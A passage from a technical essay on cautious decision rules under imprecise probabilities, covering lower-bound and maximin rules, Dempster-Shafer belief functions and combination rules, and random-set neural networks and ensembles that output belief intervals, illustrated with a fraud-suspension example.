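Ma and Denœux (2019), in *Making Set-Valued Predictions in Evidential Classification*, describe a similar division among classifiers that can predict several classes at once. Some compare single classes and keep those that are not ruled out, so they return only one class when the probabilities are precise. Others assign a value to each set of classes as a possible answer, so they can choose a set of several classes even when the probabilities are precise.

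Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that with c = 0.2, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. A correct lower bound above 0.8 is therefore enough to justify answering. If the credal set contains the true distribution, the lower-bound rule will answer only cases that Chow's rule would answer with the true probabilities. It will decline some of those cases, and more of them as the interval widens.

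In practice the true probabilities are unknown, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that they are especially hard to estimate with deep neural networks. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Another remedy is to calibrate the probabilities before applying the threshold. The lower-bound rule replaces the estimate with a bound, which helps only if the bound is below the true probability often enough.

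The cost of declining, c, can also vary from case to case, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* allows. If human reviewers are scarce at night, c is higher and the required belief is lower during those hours.

### Which bound is the cautious one?

Acting only when the lower bound clears a threshold can be less cautious than acting on the upper bound, as with a machine's emergency stop. Suppose the mass is 0.05 on danger, 0.70 on safety and 0.25 on the whole frame, so danger has belief 0.05 and plausibility 0.30. Stopping in time prevents 9 units of harm, and an unnecessary stop causes 1 unit, so the threshold for stopping is 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1. The machine keeps running if its trigger uses the belief in danger, but would stop if the trigger used the plausibility.

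If we treat stopping as the action and carrying on as the fallback, the expected impact of stopping lies between

$$0.05\times 9-0.95\times 1=-0.5\quad\text{and}\quad 0.30\times 9-0.70\times 1=2.0.$$

The lower bound is below zero, so the lower-bound rule would keep the machine running, even though the evidence allows a 30% chance of danger. If we instead treat continuing as the action and stopping as the fallback, the impacts change sign and the interval runs from −2.0 to 0.5. The lower bound is still below zero, but the rule now stops the machine. The machine may continue only if the belief in safety exceeds 0.9, and that belief is 0.70.

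The designer should therefore take the lower bound on the option whose error is worse. Carrying on in danger brings a loss of 9 and stopping needlessly a loss of 1, so carrying on needs justification. For the account, a wrong suspension brings a loss of 20 and a wrong decision to wait a loss of at most 10, so suspension needs justification. If the system has no evidence, all the mass is on the whole frame, and with a threshold of zero the system takes the fallback whenever the action could turn out worse. So the fallback should be what the designer would want to happen when there is no evidence.

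The bounds can also swap roles in software, because many programs minimise losses instead of maximising values. *Introduction to the evclass package* (Denœux, 2023) describes a classifier with a loss of 1 for naming a wrong class, 0 for the right one and 0.3 for declining to choose. The user can minimise the lower, upper or pignistic expected loss. The upper expected loss of naming a class is one minus the belief in it, so minimising it means naming a class only if its belief is above 0.7. Minimising the lower expected loss means naming a class whenever its plausibility is above 0.7. The cautious setting is therefore "upper", and an engineer who chose "lower" expecting caution would get the least cautious setting.

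### Other rules for the same intervals

Researchers have proposed several other ways to choose between options when the evidence gives only bounds. Let X be the value of suspending the account and Y the value of waiting. As before, the original masses put the expected value of X between −2.4 and 3.4 and that of Y between −6.0 and −3.2. With the weaker evidence, where 0.1 has moved from {F} to the whole frame, the intervals are −5.0 to 3.4 and −6.8 to −2.8. Denœux reviews the following rules:

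- **Maximin expected utility** selects the option with the highest lower expected value.
- **Interval dominance** removes an option if its upper expected value is below the lower expected value of another.
- **Maximality** removes an option if another has a higher expected value under every distribution in the credal set.
- **E-admissibility** keeps an option only if there is some distribution in the credal set under which it is the best of all.
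- **The Hurwicz mixture** ranks options by $\alpha\underline{E}+(1-\alpha)\overline{E}$, where α is a pessimism index between 0 and 1.
- **Pignistic expected utility** ranks options by their expected value under the pignistic probability.

| Rule | Suspends if | Original masses | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bound rule, t = 0 | $\underline{E}(X-Y)>0$ | 2.4: suspend | −0.6: defer |
| Maximin expected utility | $\underline{E}(X)>\underline{E}(Y)$ | −2.4 against −6.0: suspend | −5.0 against −6.8: suspend |
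| Interval dominance | $\underline{E}(X)>\overline{E}(Y)$ | −2.4 against −3.2: suspend | −5.0 against −2.8: both remain |
| Maximality | $\underline{E}(X-Y)>0$ | 2.4: suspend | −0.6: both remain |
| E-admissibility | $E_P(X)>E_P(Y)$ for every P | suspend | both remain |
| Hurwicz mixture, α = 0.5 | mixture is higher for X | 0.5 against −4.6: suspend | −0.8 against −4.8: suspend |
| Pignistic expected utility | $E_p(X-Y)>0$ | 4.9: suspend | 3.7: suspend |

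All the rules give the same result with the original masses. With the weaker evidence, three of them call for suspending the account and three leave both options open. The lower-bound rule uses the same test as maximality, but has the system take the fallback when neither option beats the other.

Maximin expected utility also uses lower bounds, but it limits how bad the expected result can be, while the lower-bound rule with t = 0 limits how much worse that result can be than the fallback. On the weaker evidence, maximin suspends the account because the worst case for suspending (−5.0) is better than the worst case for waiting (−6.8). But those worst cases belong to different distributions, and waiting can be better under a single distribution. If F, C and L have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, for example, waiting is worth −4.4 and suspending is worth −5.0.

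Utkin and Augustin, who describe maximin as strict aversion to ambiguity, point out a weakness that this difference helps to explain. Return to the four similar accounts, three fraudulent and one legitimate, with s = 2. Suspending is worth 6 for a fraudulent account and −20 for a legitimate one, and waiting is worth −4 and 0. The lower expected values are

$$\frac{3\times 6-20-2\times 20}{6}=-7.0\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{3\times(-4)+0-2\times 4}{6}\approx-3.3,$$

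so maximin waits. Now add a state in which the whole company collapses and both options are worth −100. It has never occurred, but it becomes the worst case for both options. The lower expected values drop to about −33.7 for suspending and −35.3 for waiting, so maximin now suspends the account. The two identical worst cases cancel, and the comparison depends only on the observed frequencies. The lower-bound rule is immune to this. The impact of suspending is 0 if the company collapses, so the worst impact is still −20 and the lower bound is still −5.0.

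If the fallback has a known, fixed value, bounding the action and the fallback separately causes no error. The lower-bound rule with t = 0 then makes the same choice between them as maximin, and interval dominance and maximality favour the action in the same cases. Troffaes gives an example with three options in *Decision making under severe uncertainty & applications in classification and risk analysis*. A company expects demand for its product to rise with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. New machinery would bring a profit of £440,000 if demand rises and £260,000 if it doesn't, while overtime would bring £420,000 or £300,000. Doing nothing would bring £370,000 either way.

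The expected profit is between £350,000 and £404,000 for machinery and between £360,000 and £396,000 for overtime. Neither lower bound reaches the £370,000 expected from doing nothing, so the lower-bound rule and maximin both select doing nothing. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility rule out none of the three options. The pignistic probability of a rise is 0.65, which makes overtime the best choice by £1,000. The Hurwicz mixture selects machinery if α, the weight on the lower bound, is below about 0.44, overtime if α is between about 0.44 and 0.72, and doing nothing if α is higher.

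When the fallback's payoff varies across scenarios, the decision can depend on which option is the fallback. Denœux's stock example also includes a steadier stock, which pays 37, 25 or 23 in the three economic scenarios. The lower bound on its expected payoff is 29.0, against 30.2 for the stock that pays 49, 70 or 2, so maximin selects the riskier stock. The expected gain from switching to the riskier stock lies between −1.2 and 25.2. Because switching in either direction could produce an expected loss, an investor who follows the lower-bound rule would keep whichever stock she already holds.

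Maximality and E-admissibility can disagree only when there are more than two options. Suppose nothing is known about which of two states is true. One option is worth 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, another is worth 0 and 10, and a third is worth 4 in both. Neither of the first two beats the third under every distribution, so maximality keeps all three. But whatever the probabilities, at least one of the first two has an expected value of 5 or more, so E-admissibility removes the third. If the third option is the fallback, the lower-bound rule with t = 0 takes it. Critics also count this choice against maximality.

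The rules also differ in how much computation they need. For n options, Denœux counts n² − n lower expectations for maximality, and n lower and n upper expectations for interval dominance. E-admissibility requires solving an optimisation problem for each option tested. The lower-bound rule compares each action only with the fallback, so it needs only n − 1 lower expectations to find every action that clears the threshold. If several do, the designer needs another rule to choose between them, such as taking the one with the highest lower bound.

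The Hurwicz mixture lets a designer choose how cautious a system should be. Beard, Butts and Gu (2023), in *Feeling Optimistic?*, use it to plan routes for a simulated sailing robot that has few samples of how wind and water will move it. A planner that considers only the lower bound avoids uncertain routes, and may need to plan very far ahead to escape a dead end. In their simulations, such planners could fail when moves had highly random outcomes, and a more optimistic setting reduced the problem. Exploring is useful for a robot that can try again, but the case for optimism is weaker when a decision is hard to reverse. Beard and colleagues define α = 0 as the most cautious setting and Denœux defines it as the boldest, so anyone copying the formula needs to check which definition it uses.

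### Arguments from preferences

The best-known evidence that people care about lower bounds comes from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. If yellow also wins in both bets, many of the same people prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No probability distribution fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse. The choices also violate the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a payoff that two options share should not affect the choice between them.

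Lower expected values fit both choices. The evidence puts a mass of 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}. With a prize of $90, the lower expected winnings in the first choice are $30 for red and $0 for black. In the second, they are $60 for "black or yellow" and $30 for "red or yellow".

Ellsberg's choices support maximin, but the lower-bound rule does not reproduce them. The expected difference between a bet on red and a bet on black lies between −$30 and $30. Adding yellow to both bets leaves this difference unchanged because the extra winnings cancel. Someone following the lower-bound rule would therefore keep whichever bet she already had, with or without yellow, and would never violate the sure-thing principle in this way. The choices support the lower-bound rule only when the alternative has a fixed value. For example, someone who would pay up to $30 for a bet on red and nothing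 for a bet on black is using the rule.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave maximin a theoretical basis in 1989. They assumed that a person ranks all options consistently, that small changes in an option don't cause jumps in the ranking, and that she never prefers an option that is worse in every state. They also assumed that her preference between two options stays the same when both are mixed with the same sure outcome in the same proportions. Their last main assumption was aversion to uncertainty, which means that if she finds two options equally good, she likes a mixture of them at least as much. In Ellsberg's urn, a person might be indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow but prefer to let a fair coin choose the colour, because the coin gives her a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the proportions of black and yellow are.

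Someone who satisfies these assumptions behaves as if she had a set of probability distributions and ranked options by their lowest expected utility over the set. The theorem derives the set from her preferences. It therefore doesn't show that a system should use the credal set a classifier produces, or that this set contains the true distribution.

Jean-Yves Jaffray started from belief functions instead. As Denœux explains, Jaffray applied von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions about gambles with known probabilities to mass functions over outcomes. A person must rank all the mass functions, her ranking must be continuous, and mixing each of two mass functions with the same third one must not reverse her preference between them. The value of an option is then the mass-weighted average of the values she gives to the sets of outcomes. Under the dominance assumption from the previous section,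 the value of each set depends only on its worst and best members.

A result by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz, which Denœux cites, independently supports that last step. They showed that, under certain assumptions, only the worst and best results can matter for choices made in total ignorance. One of their assumptions is that deleting a duplicate state should not change the choice. Averaging over states violates it. With no information about the three economic scenarios, the stock with the best average payoff pays 22, 76 or 25. If we split the first scenario according to whether there is life on Mars, the stock that pays 49, 70 or 2 has the best average instead.

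Jaffray's theory, however, permits the caution of the lower-bound rule without requiring it. The theory gives each person a pessimism index for every pair of worst and best outcomes, and the lower bound is the special case in which the index is always 1. A person with this index treats an unknown impact between −20 and 10 as if it were a certain −20. Someone with an index of 0, who always expects the best, satisfies the same axioms. A designer therefore has to defend the rule's caution on other grounds, such as the harm that a wrong suspension does to people who never agreed to the risk.

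Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory and Jaffray's both assume that a person can rank every pair of options, so neither lets her defer when the evidence is too weak to compare them. Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probabilities drops this assumption. He interprets a lower expected value as the highest price a person is willing to pay for an uncertain reward. If the lower expected impact of an action is positive, she would pay something to exchange the fallback for the action. Denœux interprets the same condition without a credal set. On his interpretation, a person who takes the action expects to do better than one who takes the fallback, even if everything the evidence leaves open turns out in favour of the person who takes the fallback.

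This is the closest justification for the test in the lower-bound rule, but it applies only when the action clears the threshold. When the interval contains zero, Walley's theory permits either option, and taking the fallback is an additional choice by the designer.

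## How can a classifier be made to output a belief function?

The running example gave the masses for the account. In practice, they have to be estimated from past cases, and most classifiers output only one probability per class. Researchers have built belief functions, or bounds that work like them, from counts of similar cases, individual neighbours, neural networks that score sets of classes, and the disagreement between several networks. The calculation of the lower expected impact is almost the same for each method, but a lower bound of 2.4 can mean quite different things depending on which method produced it.

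### Counting similar cases

Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model needs only counts. The previous section used it for the four and the twenty similar accounts, giving an answer seen n times in N cases a belief of n/(N + s). The answer's plausibility is (n + s)/(N + s), because the remaining mass of s/(N + s) is on the whole frame.

With s = 1, nine frauds in ten cases give a belief of 9/11, or 0.818, and a plausibility of 10/11, or 0.909. With 900 frauds in 1,000 cases, the bounds are about 0.899 and 0.900. The observed frequency is 0.9 both times, but the width of the interval falls from 0.091 to 0.001. The width is always s/(N + s), so the proportion of frauds among the N cases doesn't affect it.

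The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian who wants to estimate the frequencies of several answers starts from a prior distribution, and a prior of the Dirichlet type works like a handful of imaginary cases added to the real ones. If there are s imaginary cases and a share $t_i$ of them goes to answer i, the estimated probability of that answer is

$$\frac{n_i+s\,t_i}{N+s}.$$

*Robust Inference of Trees* points out that choosing equal shares would again make the result depend on how the list of answers is drawn up. Walley's solution is to keep every possible choice of shares. As the share $t_i$ goes from 0 to 1, the estimate moves from the lower bound to the upper one. The result matches the belief function exactly, because choosing the shares is the same as dividing the mass s/(N + s) among the members of the frame.

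The parameter s controls how fast the bounds converge as cases accumulate. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) reports Walley's suggestion that s should be at most 2. Choosing 1 or 2 makes a negligible difference with 1,000 cases but can change the decision with only a few. Suppose again that only fraud justifies suspension, so the system needs a belief above 0.667. If every similar account so far was fraudulent, three accounts are enough with s = 1, while s = 2 requires five.

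To make a classifier out of this, the designer also has to say which past cases count as similar. A decision tree does so by sorting cases into leaves. A credal decision tree, which the survey also covers, uses imprecise probabilities, so a leaf with ten cases gives a much wider interval than a leaf with a thousand. The weakness is that a completely new kind of account still lands in some leaf, and if that leaf holds many cases, the interval will be narrow.

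Even when the cases are alike, the lower bound is not a confidence limit. If the true rate of fraud were 70%, ten cases would still include nine or more frauds about 15% of the time, and the lower bound would then be at least 0.818, which is too high. *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) proposes another belief function for counts, in which conclusions about the relative probabilities of some categories depend only on the data for those categories.

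### Treating each neighbour as a piece of evidence

In 1995 Denœux proposed a method that doesn't need a fixed group of similar cases. It finds the past cases nearest to the new one and treats each as a separate, rather weak witness. A fraudulent neighbour is evidence of fraud, and the evidence gets weaker with distance. A neighbour at distance d puts the following mass on its own class and leaves the rest on the whole frame:

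$$\alpha\,e^{-\gamma d^2}.$$

The constant α, slightly below 1, caps how much a single neighbour can contribute, and γ sets how quickly the contribution falls with distance. With α = 0.95 and γ = 1, a neighbour at distance 1 contributes a mass of 0.35 to its class, and one at distance 2 contributes only 0.02.

The classifier then has to merge the neighbours' mass functions into one, which is the job of Dempster's rule. For two sources with masses m₁ and m₂, the combined mass of a non-empty set A is

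$$m(A)=\frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B\cap C=A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C),\qquad K=\sum_{B\cap C=\emptyset} m_1(B)\,m_2(C).$$

Dempster's rule pairs each set from the first source with each set from the second, multiplies their masses, and assigns the product to whatever the two sets have in common. The products from pairs with nothing in common add up to the conflict K. The rule discards these pairs, since the two sources can't both be right, and divides the remaining masses by 1 − K so that they sum to one again. A classifier can combine any number of sources this way, in any order.

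Suppose the account has three close neighbours. Two were fraudulent, with masses of 0.6 and 0.5 on fraud, and one was legitimate, with a mass of 0.3 on "legitimate". Combining the two fraudulent neighbours gives a mass of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 on fraud. The conflict with the third is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so the remaining masses are divided by 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. This gives 0.56/0.76 = 0.74 on fraud, 0.06/0.76 = 0.08 on "legitimate" and 0.14/0.76 = 0.18 on the whole frame. Fraud therefore has a belief of 0.74 and a plausibility of 0.74 + 0.18 = 0.92.

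If the same three neighbours were far away and contributed a mass of only 0.02 each, fraud would have a belief of 0.04 and a plausibility of 0.98. An ordinary vote among the neighbours would give fraud a probability of 2/3 whether they were near or far. For the account with many look-alikes, half of them frauds, ten fraudulent and ten legitimate neighbours with masses of 0.2 each give fraud a belief of 0.47 and a plausibility of 0.53. The method therefore separates chance in the outcome from lack of evidence, at least when distance is a good guide to relevance.

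Comparing every new case with all the old ones is slow, so in 2000 Denœux replaced the neighbours with a small number of prototypes in a neural network. Training adjusts the prototypes' positions and how far their influence extends, and a prototype may divide its mass between several classes. In 2021 Zheng Tong, Philippe Xu and Denœux put such a layer on top of a convolutional network, the usual kind for images. This layer measures distances between features that the network has learned, which makes the distances more useful for familiar images. However, an unfamiliar image can end up with nearly the same features as a familiar one, and it will then get an unjustifiably narrow interval.

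### Counting the same evidence twice

Dempster's rule multiplies masses, which makes sense only if the sources are independent. Suppose two fraud-detection services each put 0.6 on fraud and 0.4 on the whole frame. The combined belief in fraud is the probability that at least one of them is reliable, which is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. This is above the required 0.667, so the system suspends the account. But if the second service copies the first, they are reliable or unreliable together, so the belief should stay at 0.6 and the system should defer. With a gain of 10 for a correct suspension and a loss of 20 for a wrong one, wrongly assuming independence raises the lower bound on impact from −2 to +5.2.

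Partial copying is more common than complete copying. If the second service repeats the first service's result with probability c and is otherwise independent, the belief is 0.84 − 0.24c, which stays above 0.667 until c reaches about 0.72. The designer can therefore tolerate some dependence, but needs a rough idea of how the sources got their information. The masses can't provide this, because the two services agree completely and the conflict K is zero whether or not one copied the other.

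Neighbours can also be copies of one another. If one gang opened ten accounts with the same script, and each account puts a mass of 0.2 on fraud, Dempster's rule raises the belief to 0.89, although it might be fairer to count the ten accounts as one case. The problem is somewhat smaller with prototypes, because the network trains them together and can shrink the masses of those that overlap. But this training improves the combined prediction and does not guarantee that the interval around it has the right width.

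Denœux's cautious rule addresses this problem. Each service supports only fraud and leaves a mass of 0.4 on the whole frame. Dempster's rule multiplies these two masses to get 0.16, while the cautious rule keeps the smaller one, 0.4, so the belief in fraud remains 0.6. Combining a source with itself therefore changes nothing. For two services like these, 0.6 is also the lowest belief possible however they are related, because the chance that at least one is reliable can't be lower than the chance that the first one is. For more complicated mass functions, the rule first breaks each one into pieces that support a single set, which requires every source to leave some mass on the whole frame.

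The cautious rule also ignores real confirmation. If the two services are independent, the belief should be 0.84, but the rule keeps it at 0.6 and the system defers on an account that it had good reason to suspend. Adding any number of independent sources at 0.6 would not raise the belief.

An older remedy is discounting, in which the designer multiplies all of a source's masses by a reliability r and adds the remaining 1 − r to the mass on the whole frame. Discounting corrects poorly for copying. With r = 0.8, each service puts 0.48 on fraud, and their combined belief is still 0.73. The designer would need r = 0.61 to bring it back to 0.6, and anyone who knows enough about the overlap to choose that number could drop one of the services instead.

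### Sources that contradict each other

Discounting is more useful against Lotfi Zadeh's objection, the best-known one to Dempster's rule. Two doctors examine a patient. The first puts 0.99 on meningitis and 0.01 on a brain tumour. The second puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on a brain tumour. They share only the tumour diagnosis, which gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict, which Dempster's rule discards, and rescaling gives the tumour a belief of 1. The lower-bound rule would then approve surgery at any threshold below the full benefit of operating on a tumour, even though both doctors considered a tumour very unlikely.

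Defenders of Dempster's rule reply that the masses are at fault. The first doctor gives concussion a plausibility of zero, meaning it is impossible, and the second does the same for meningitis. If both are right, only the tumour is left. This is a fair defence of the logic, but real classifiers often output near-zero numbers that nobody should take literally, so a system that uses the rule needs some protection against them.

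*Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the remedies into those that change the combination rule and those that adjust the sources before combining them. Ronald Yager's rule assigns the conflicting mass to the whole frame instead of discarding it. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade assume that at least one source is right, so they assign each conflicting product to the union of the two sets. The table compares these two rules with discounting both doctors by 10%.

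| Method | Belief in tumour | Where the rest of the mass goes |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 1 | nowhere |
| Dempster's rule after discounting (r = 0.9) | 0.01 | 0.47 each on meningitis and concussion, 0.05 on the whole frame |
| Yager | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the whole frame |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.0001 | 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.01 each on the two other pairs |

Even a little doubt about the doctors removes the paradox. For a lower-bound rule, Yager's version has a practical advantage because it turns disagreement into ignorance, so the system defers without a separate check for conflict. Dubois and Prade's version keeps more information and could still justify a treatment that helps with both meningitis and concussion.

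To discount sources properly, the designer needs to know how reliable each one is. Li and colleagues estimate this from past mistakes. They group past cases into contexts, and when the combined decision was wrong, they lower the weight of the sources that contributed to the error in that context and raise the weight of the best one. This is sensible when the same sources work together for a long time, but it measures accuracy, not independence, so two accurate services that copy each other would both keep high weights.

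### Networks that score sets of classes

A neural network can output a belief for each set of classes directly, instead of combining weak pieces of evidence. In *Random-Set Neural Networks*, Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025) turn an existing image classifier into such a network by replacing its last layer and its loss function, the score that training is meant to minimise.

The first step is to choose the sets. A hundred classes have about 10³⁰ possible sets, so the network can cover only a selection, which Manchingal and colleagues call a budget. The budget contains each class on its own plus a fixed number of larger sets whose members look alike. To find these larger sets, they run the training images through a trained network, compress the resulting features to three dimensions, and draw an ellipsoid around 95% of each class. They then rank the sets by overlap, which is the volume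 shared by all the ellipsoids in a set divided by the total volume they cover. The search starts with pairs and stops when larger sets no longer change the ranking. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they keep 20 sets, including "cat or dog", "deer or horse" and "automobile or truck".

The second step is to encode the labels. A training image gets a target of 1 for every set that contains its true class and 0 for every other set. In the running example, a hijacked account would have a target of 1 for {C}, {F, C} and {C, L}, and 0 for {F}, {L} and {F, L}.

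The network outputs a number $b_A$ between 0 and 1 for each set A in the budget O. If $y_A$ is the target, the loss for one image is

$$-\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{A\in O}\big[y_A\log b_A+(1-y_A)\log(1-b_A)\big]+\lambda_1 M_-+\lambda_2 M_+.$$

The sum is the standard loss for yes-or-no questions, applied here to whether each set contains the true class. The other two terms are penalties that push the outputs towards a valid belief function. M₋ is the total of any negative masses, and M₊ is the amount by which the masses add up to more than one (averaged over a batch of images). Manchingal and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.001 because larger values reduced accuracy.

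The last step is to recover the masses by subtraction, starting from the smallest sets. Suppose the network outputs 0.45 for F, 0.20 for C, 0.05 for L and 0.75 for {F, C}, and the budget has no other sets. The mass on {F, C} is 0.75 − 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.10. The masses so far add up to 0.80, so the remaining 0.20 goes to the whole frame.

The penalties are only soft constraints, so a mass can still come out negative. If the output for {F, C} were 0.60, its mass would be −0.05. Manchingal and colleagues replace negative masses with zero after training and assign any shortfall in the total to the whole frame. This repair can make the lower bound less cautious. In this example, it raises the belief in "F or C" from the network's output of 0.60 to 0.65.

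*Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same kind of output layer to classify the nodes of a graph. By default, its budget includes every non-empty set of classes.

### What the width of the interval measures

The recipe raises the question of where the ignorance comes from. To see why, consider what the loss would produce with unlimited data. Take all the accounts with a particular set of features, and let q be the share of them whose true class lies in A. The expected loss for an output of b on that set is

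$$-q\log b-(1-q)\log(1-b),$$

and its derivative, −q/b + (1 − q)/(1 − b), is zero exactly when b = q. So with enough data, and a network flexible enough to fit them, each output tends to the ordinary probability that the true class is in the set.

The probability of a set of classes is the sum of its members' probabilities, so sets with more than one class end up with no mass. If 60% of these accounts are fraudulent, 30% hijacked and 10% legitimate, the outputs tend to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the single classes and 0.9 for {F, C} (fraudulent or hijacked), whose mass is 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 0. These masses are valid, so both penalties are zero and don't change the result. The minimum of the complete published loss is therefore a probability distribution, and belief equals plausibility for every claim.

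Intervals of zero width are acceptable in the limit of unlimited data, where epistemic uncertainty is supposed to vanish. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) treats this as a basic requirement for any method. With finite data, the interval should be wide enough to reflect what is missing, but the loss doesn't determine that width. Every training target is a belief function with all of its mass on one class, so no target represents ignorance, and a network that fitted its training set perfectly would also output intervals of zero width on that set.

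A trained network has a positive width when its outputs are not additive. It learns a separate yes-or-no prediction for each set, and these predictions may be inconsistent for an unfamiliar input. The output for "cat or dog" may be high while those for "cat" and "dog" are both low, or all the outputs may be low, in which case most of the mass goes to the whole frame. This plausibly happens more often far from the training data. But the width then measures how inconsistent the outputs are, which is at best an indirect sign of missing evidence, since the outputs could also be consistent and wrong.

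Manchingal and colleagues instead interpret the width, as the size of the credal set, to represent the epistemic uncertainty that comes from small or unrepresentative training sets. They acknowledge in their appendix that the network treats each set as a separate binary problem, but argue that it still learns the relationships between sets from patterns in the data. They support their use of the width mostly with experimental results. For example, the average width was 0.007 on CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.260 on pictures of house numbers, which the network had not been trained on.

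This is good evidence that the width is a useful warning sign, but much weaker evidence that the lower end of the interval is a lower bound on anything. Other results in the same work also suggest caution. When the network had an output for every possible set, the average width on the CIFAR-10 photographs was 0.048, about seven times as large as with the chosen 20. Choosing the 20 sets with a different method of compressing the features raised the average width on the house numbers from 0.260 to 0.341. The widths vary a lot from image to image, but the training photographs were the same throughout, so missing data can't explain these changes in the average.

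A better loss function may not solve the problem. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) studied related networks, which output a distribution over probability distributions. They proved a theorem and concluded from it that there seems to be no loss function that gives such a network an incentive to report its epistemic uncertainty faithfully, the way standard losses do for ordinary probabilities. The theorem doesn't cover belief functions, but the difficulty looks similar, because a label shows which class occurred and not how much epistemic uncertainty the network should report.

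### Random sets in language models

A language model is also a classifier, since it repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Random-Set Large Language Models*, apply the same construction to three language models. Llama 2, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which would give about half a billion pairs alone. To limit the number of sets, they group tokens with similar internal representations into 8,000 clusters and add these to the single tokens, which gives the last layer 40,000 outputs. The labels and penalties are as before, and the loss is the same but averaged over all the positions in a text.

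They illustrate the purpose with the sentence "Joe likes to play", followed by either "baseball" or "basketball". A belief of 0.5 in each word would mean that both continuations are equally good, while a belief of 0 in each and 1 in the pair would mean that it is unknown which one is right. But by the derivation above, unlimited training on texts where the two words are equally common leads to a belief of 0.5 in each. The model can assign 0 to each word and 1 to the pair only if its learning is incomplete and some cluster contains both words.

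Bounds on the next token also don't directly give bounds on impact, which need a frame of possible states of the world. One way to get such a frame is to turn the question into multiple choice. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical questions with four options. Its models have 14 outputs, one for each single option, pair and triple, and any remaining mass goes to the full set of four.

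Their training differs in two ways. The model repairs its masses during training as well as afterwards, and the main part of the loss depends only on the pignistic probability of the correct answer. That part can't determine the width, because many belief functions have the same pignistic probabilities. Only the yes-or-no loss for sets, which is still included with a weight of 0.1, determines the masses, and with unlimited data it again drives the width to zero.

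Achara and colleagues also show that the normalisation step of the repair can let "other answer groups" influence the width of an answer's interval. If the masses add up to more than one after the negative ones have been removed, the model divides them all by the total. Suppose the set {B, C} and the single answer A both start with 0.6. The total is 1.2, so each ends up with 0.5, and C has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.5. If the value for A rises to 0.9 and the value for {B, C} stays the same, the total is 1.5 and the plausibility of C falls to 0.4. The lower-bound rule may therefore be applied to an interval that an excessive output for another set has narrowed.

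### Bounds from an ensemble

The remaining approach uses bounds on each class's probability instead of masses. An engineer trains several ordinary networks on the same task, usually with different random starting points, and takes the smallest and largest probabilities they give each class as the bounds. Achara and colleagues describe the Credal Wrapper as constructing bounds from the predictions of an existing ensemble. Credal Deep Ensembles instead combine networks that already output bounds.

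Suppose three networks assess the account from the running example, where suspension has an impact of 10 for fraud, 2 for hijacking and −20 for a legitimate account:

| | F | C | L | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Network 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Network 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5.4 |
| Smallest | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Largest | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | |

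The credal set contains every distribution that lies within the bounds for all classes. The worst of them gives L its maximum of 0.3 and F its minimum of 0.5, which leaves 0.2 for C. Its expected impact is 5.0 + 0.4 − 6.0 = −0.6, so with a threshold of zero the system defers. If the system used only the three networks' distributions and their mixtures, the lowest expected impact would be 0.2 and it would suspend the account. Keeping only the bounds for each class discards information about which probabilities occur together, and the engineer has to decide whether the extra caution is wanted.

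In this example the bounds happen to match a belief function, with masses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 on the single answers and 0.1 on each of the three pairs. Other bounds match no belief function. Suppose each network rules out a different answer and splits its probability equally between the other two, so they output (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). Every single answer then has a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 0.5. Every pair has a lower bound of 0.5, since the answer outside it can't have more than 0.5. With no mass on the single answers, each of the three pairs would need a mass of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. Masses must sum to 1, so the whole frame would need a mass of −0.5, but a belief function can't have negative masses.

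The system can still follow the lower-bound rule by minimising expected impact over the credal set directly, which is easy when the bounds apply only to single classes. Here the minimum is −9, from the distribution (0, 0.5, 0.5). Another option is to replace the bounds with a belief function that is a little more cautious. A mass of 1/3 on each pair of classes would work, but it reduces the lower bound on impact from −9 to about −12.7.

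An ensemble's interval measures disagreement between networks that learned from the same data. If they all make the same error, they will agree and the interval will be narrow. Taking the minimum at least avoids counting each network as independent evidence. If five networks each put 0.6 on fraud and leave the rest undecided, Dempster's rule would produce a belief of 0.99, while the minimum would still be 0.6. Adding a network can only widen the interval or leave it unchanged, so the lower bound also depends on how many networks the engineer trains.

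## When is a calibrated probability enough?

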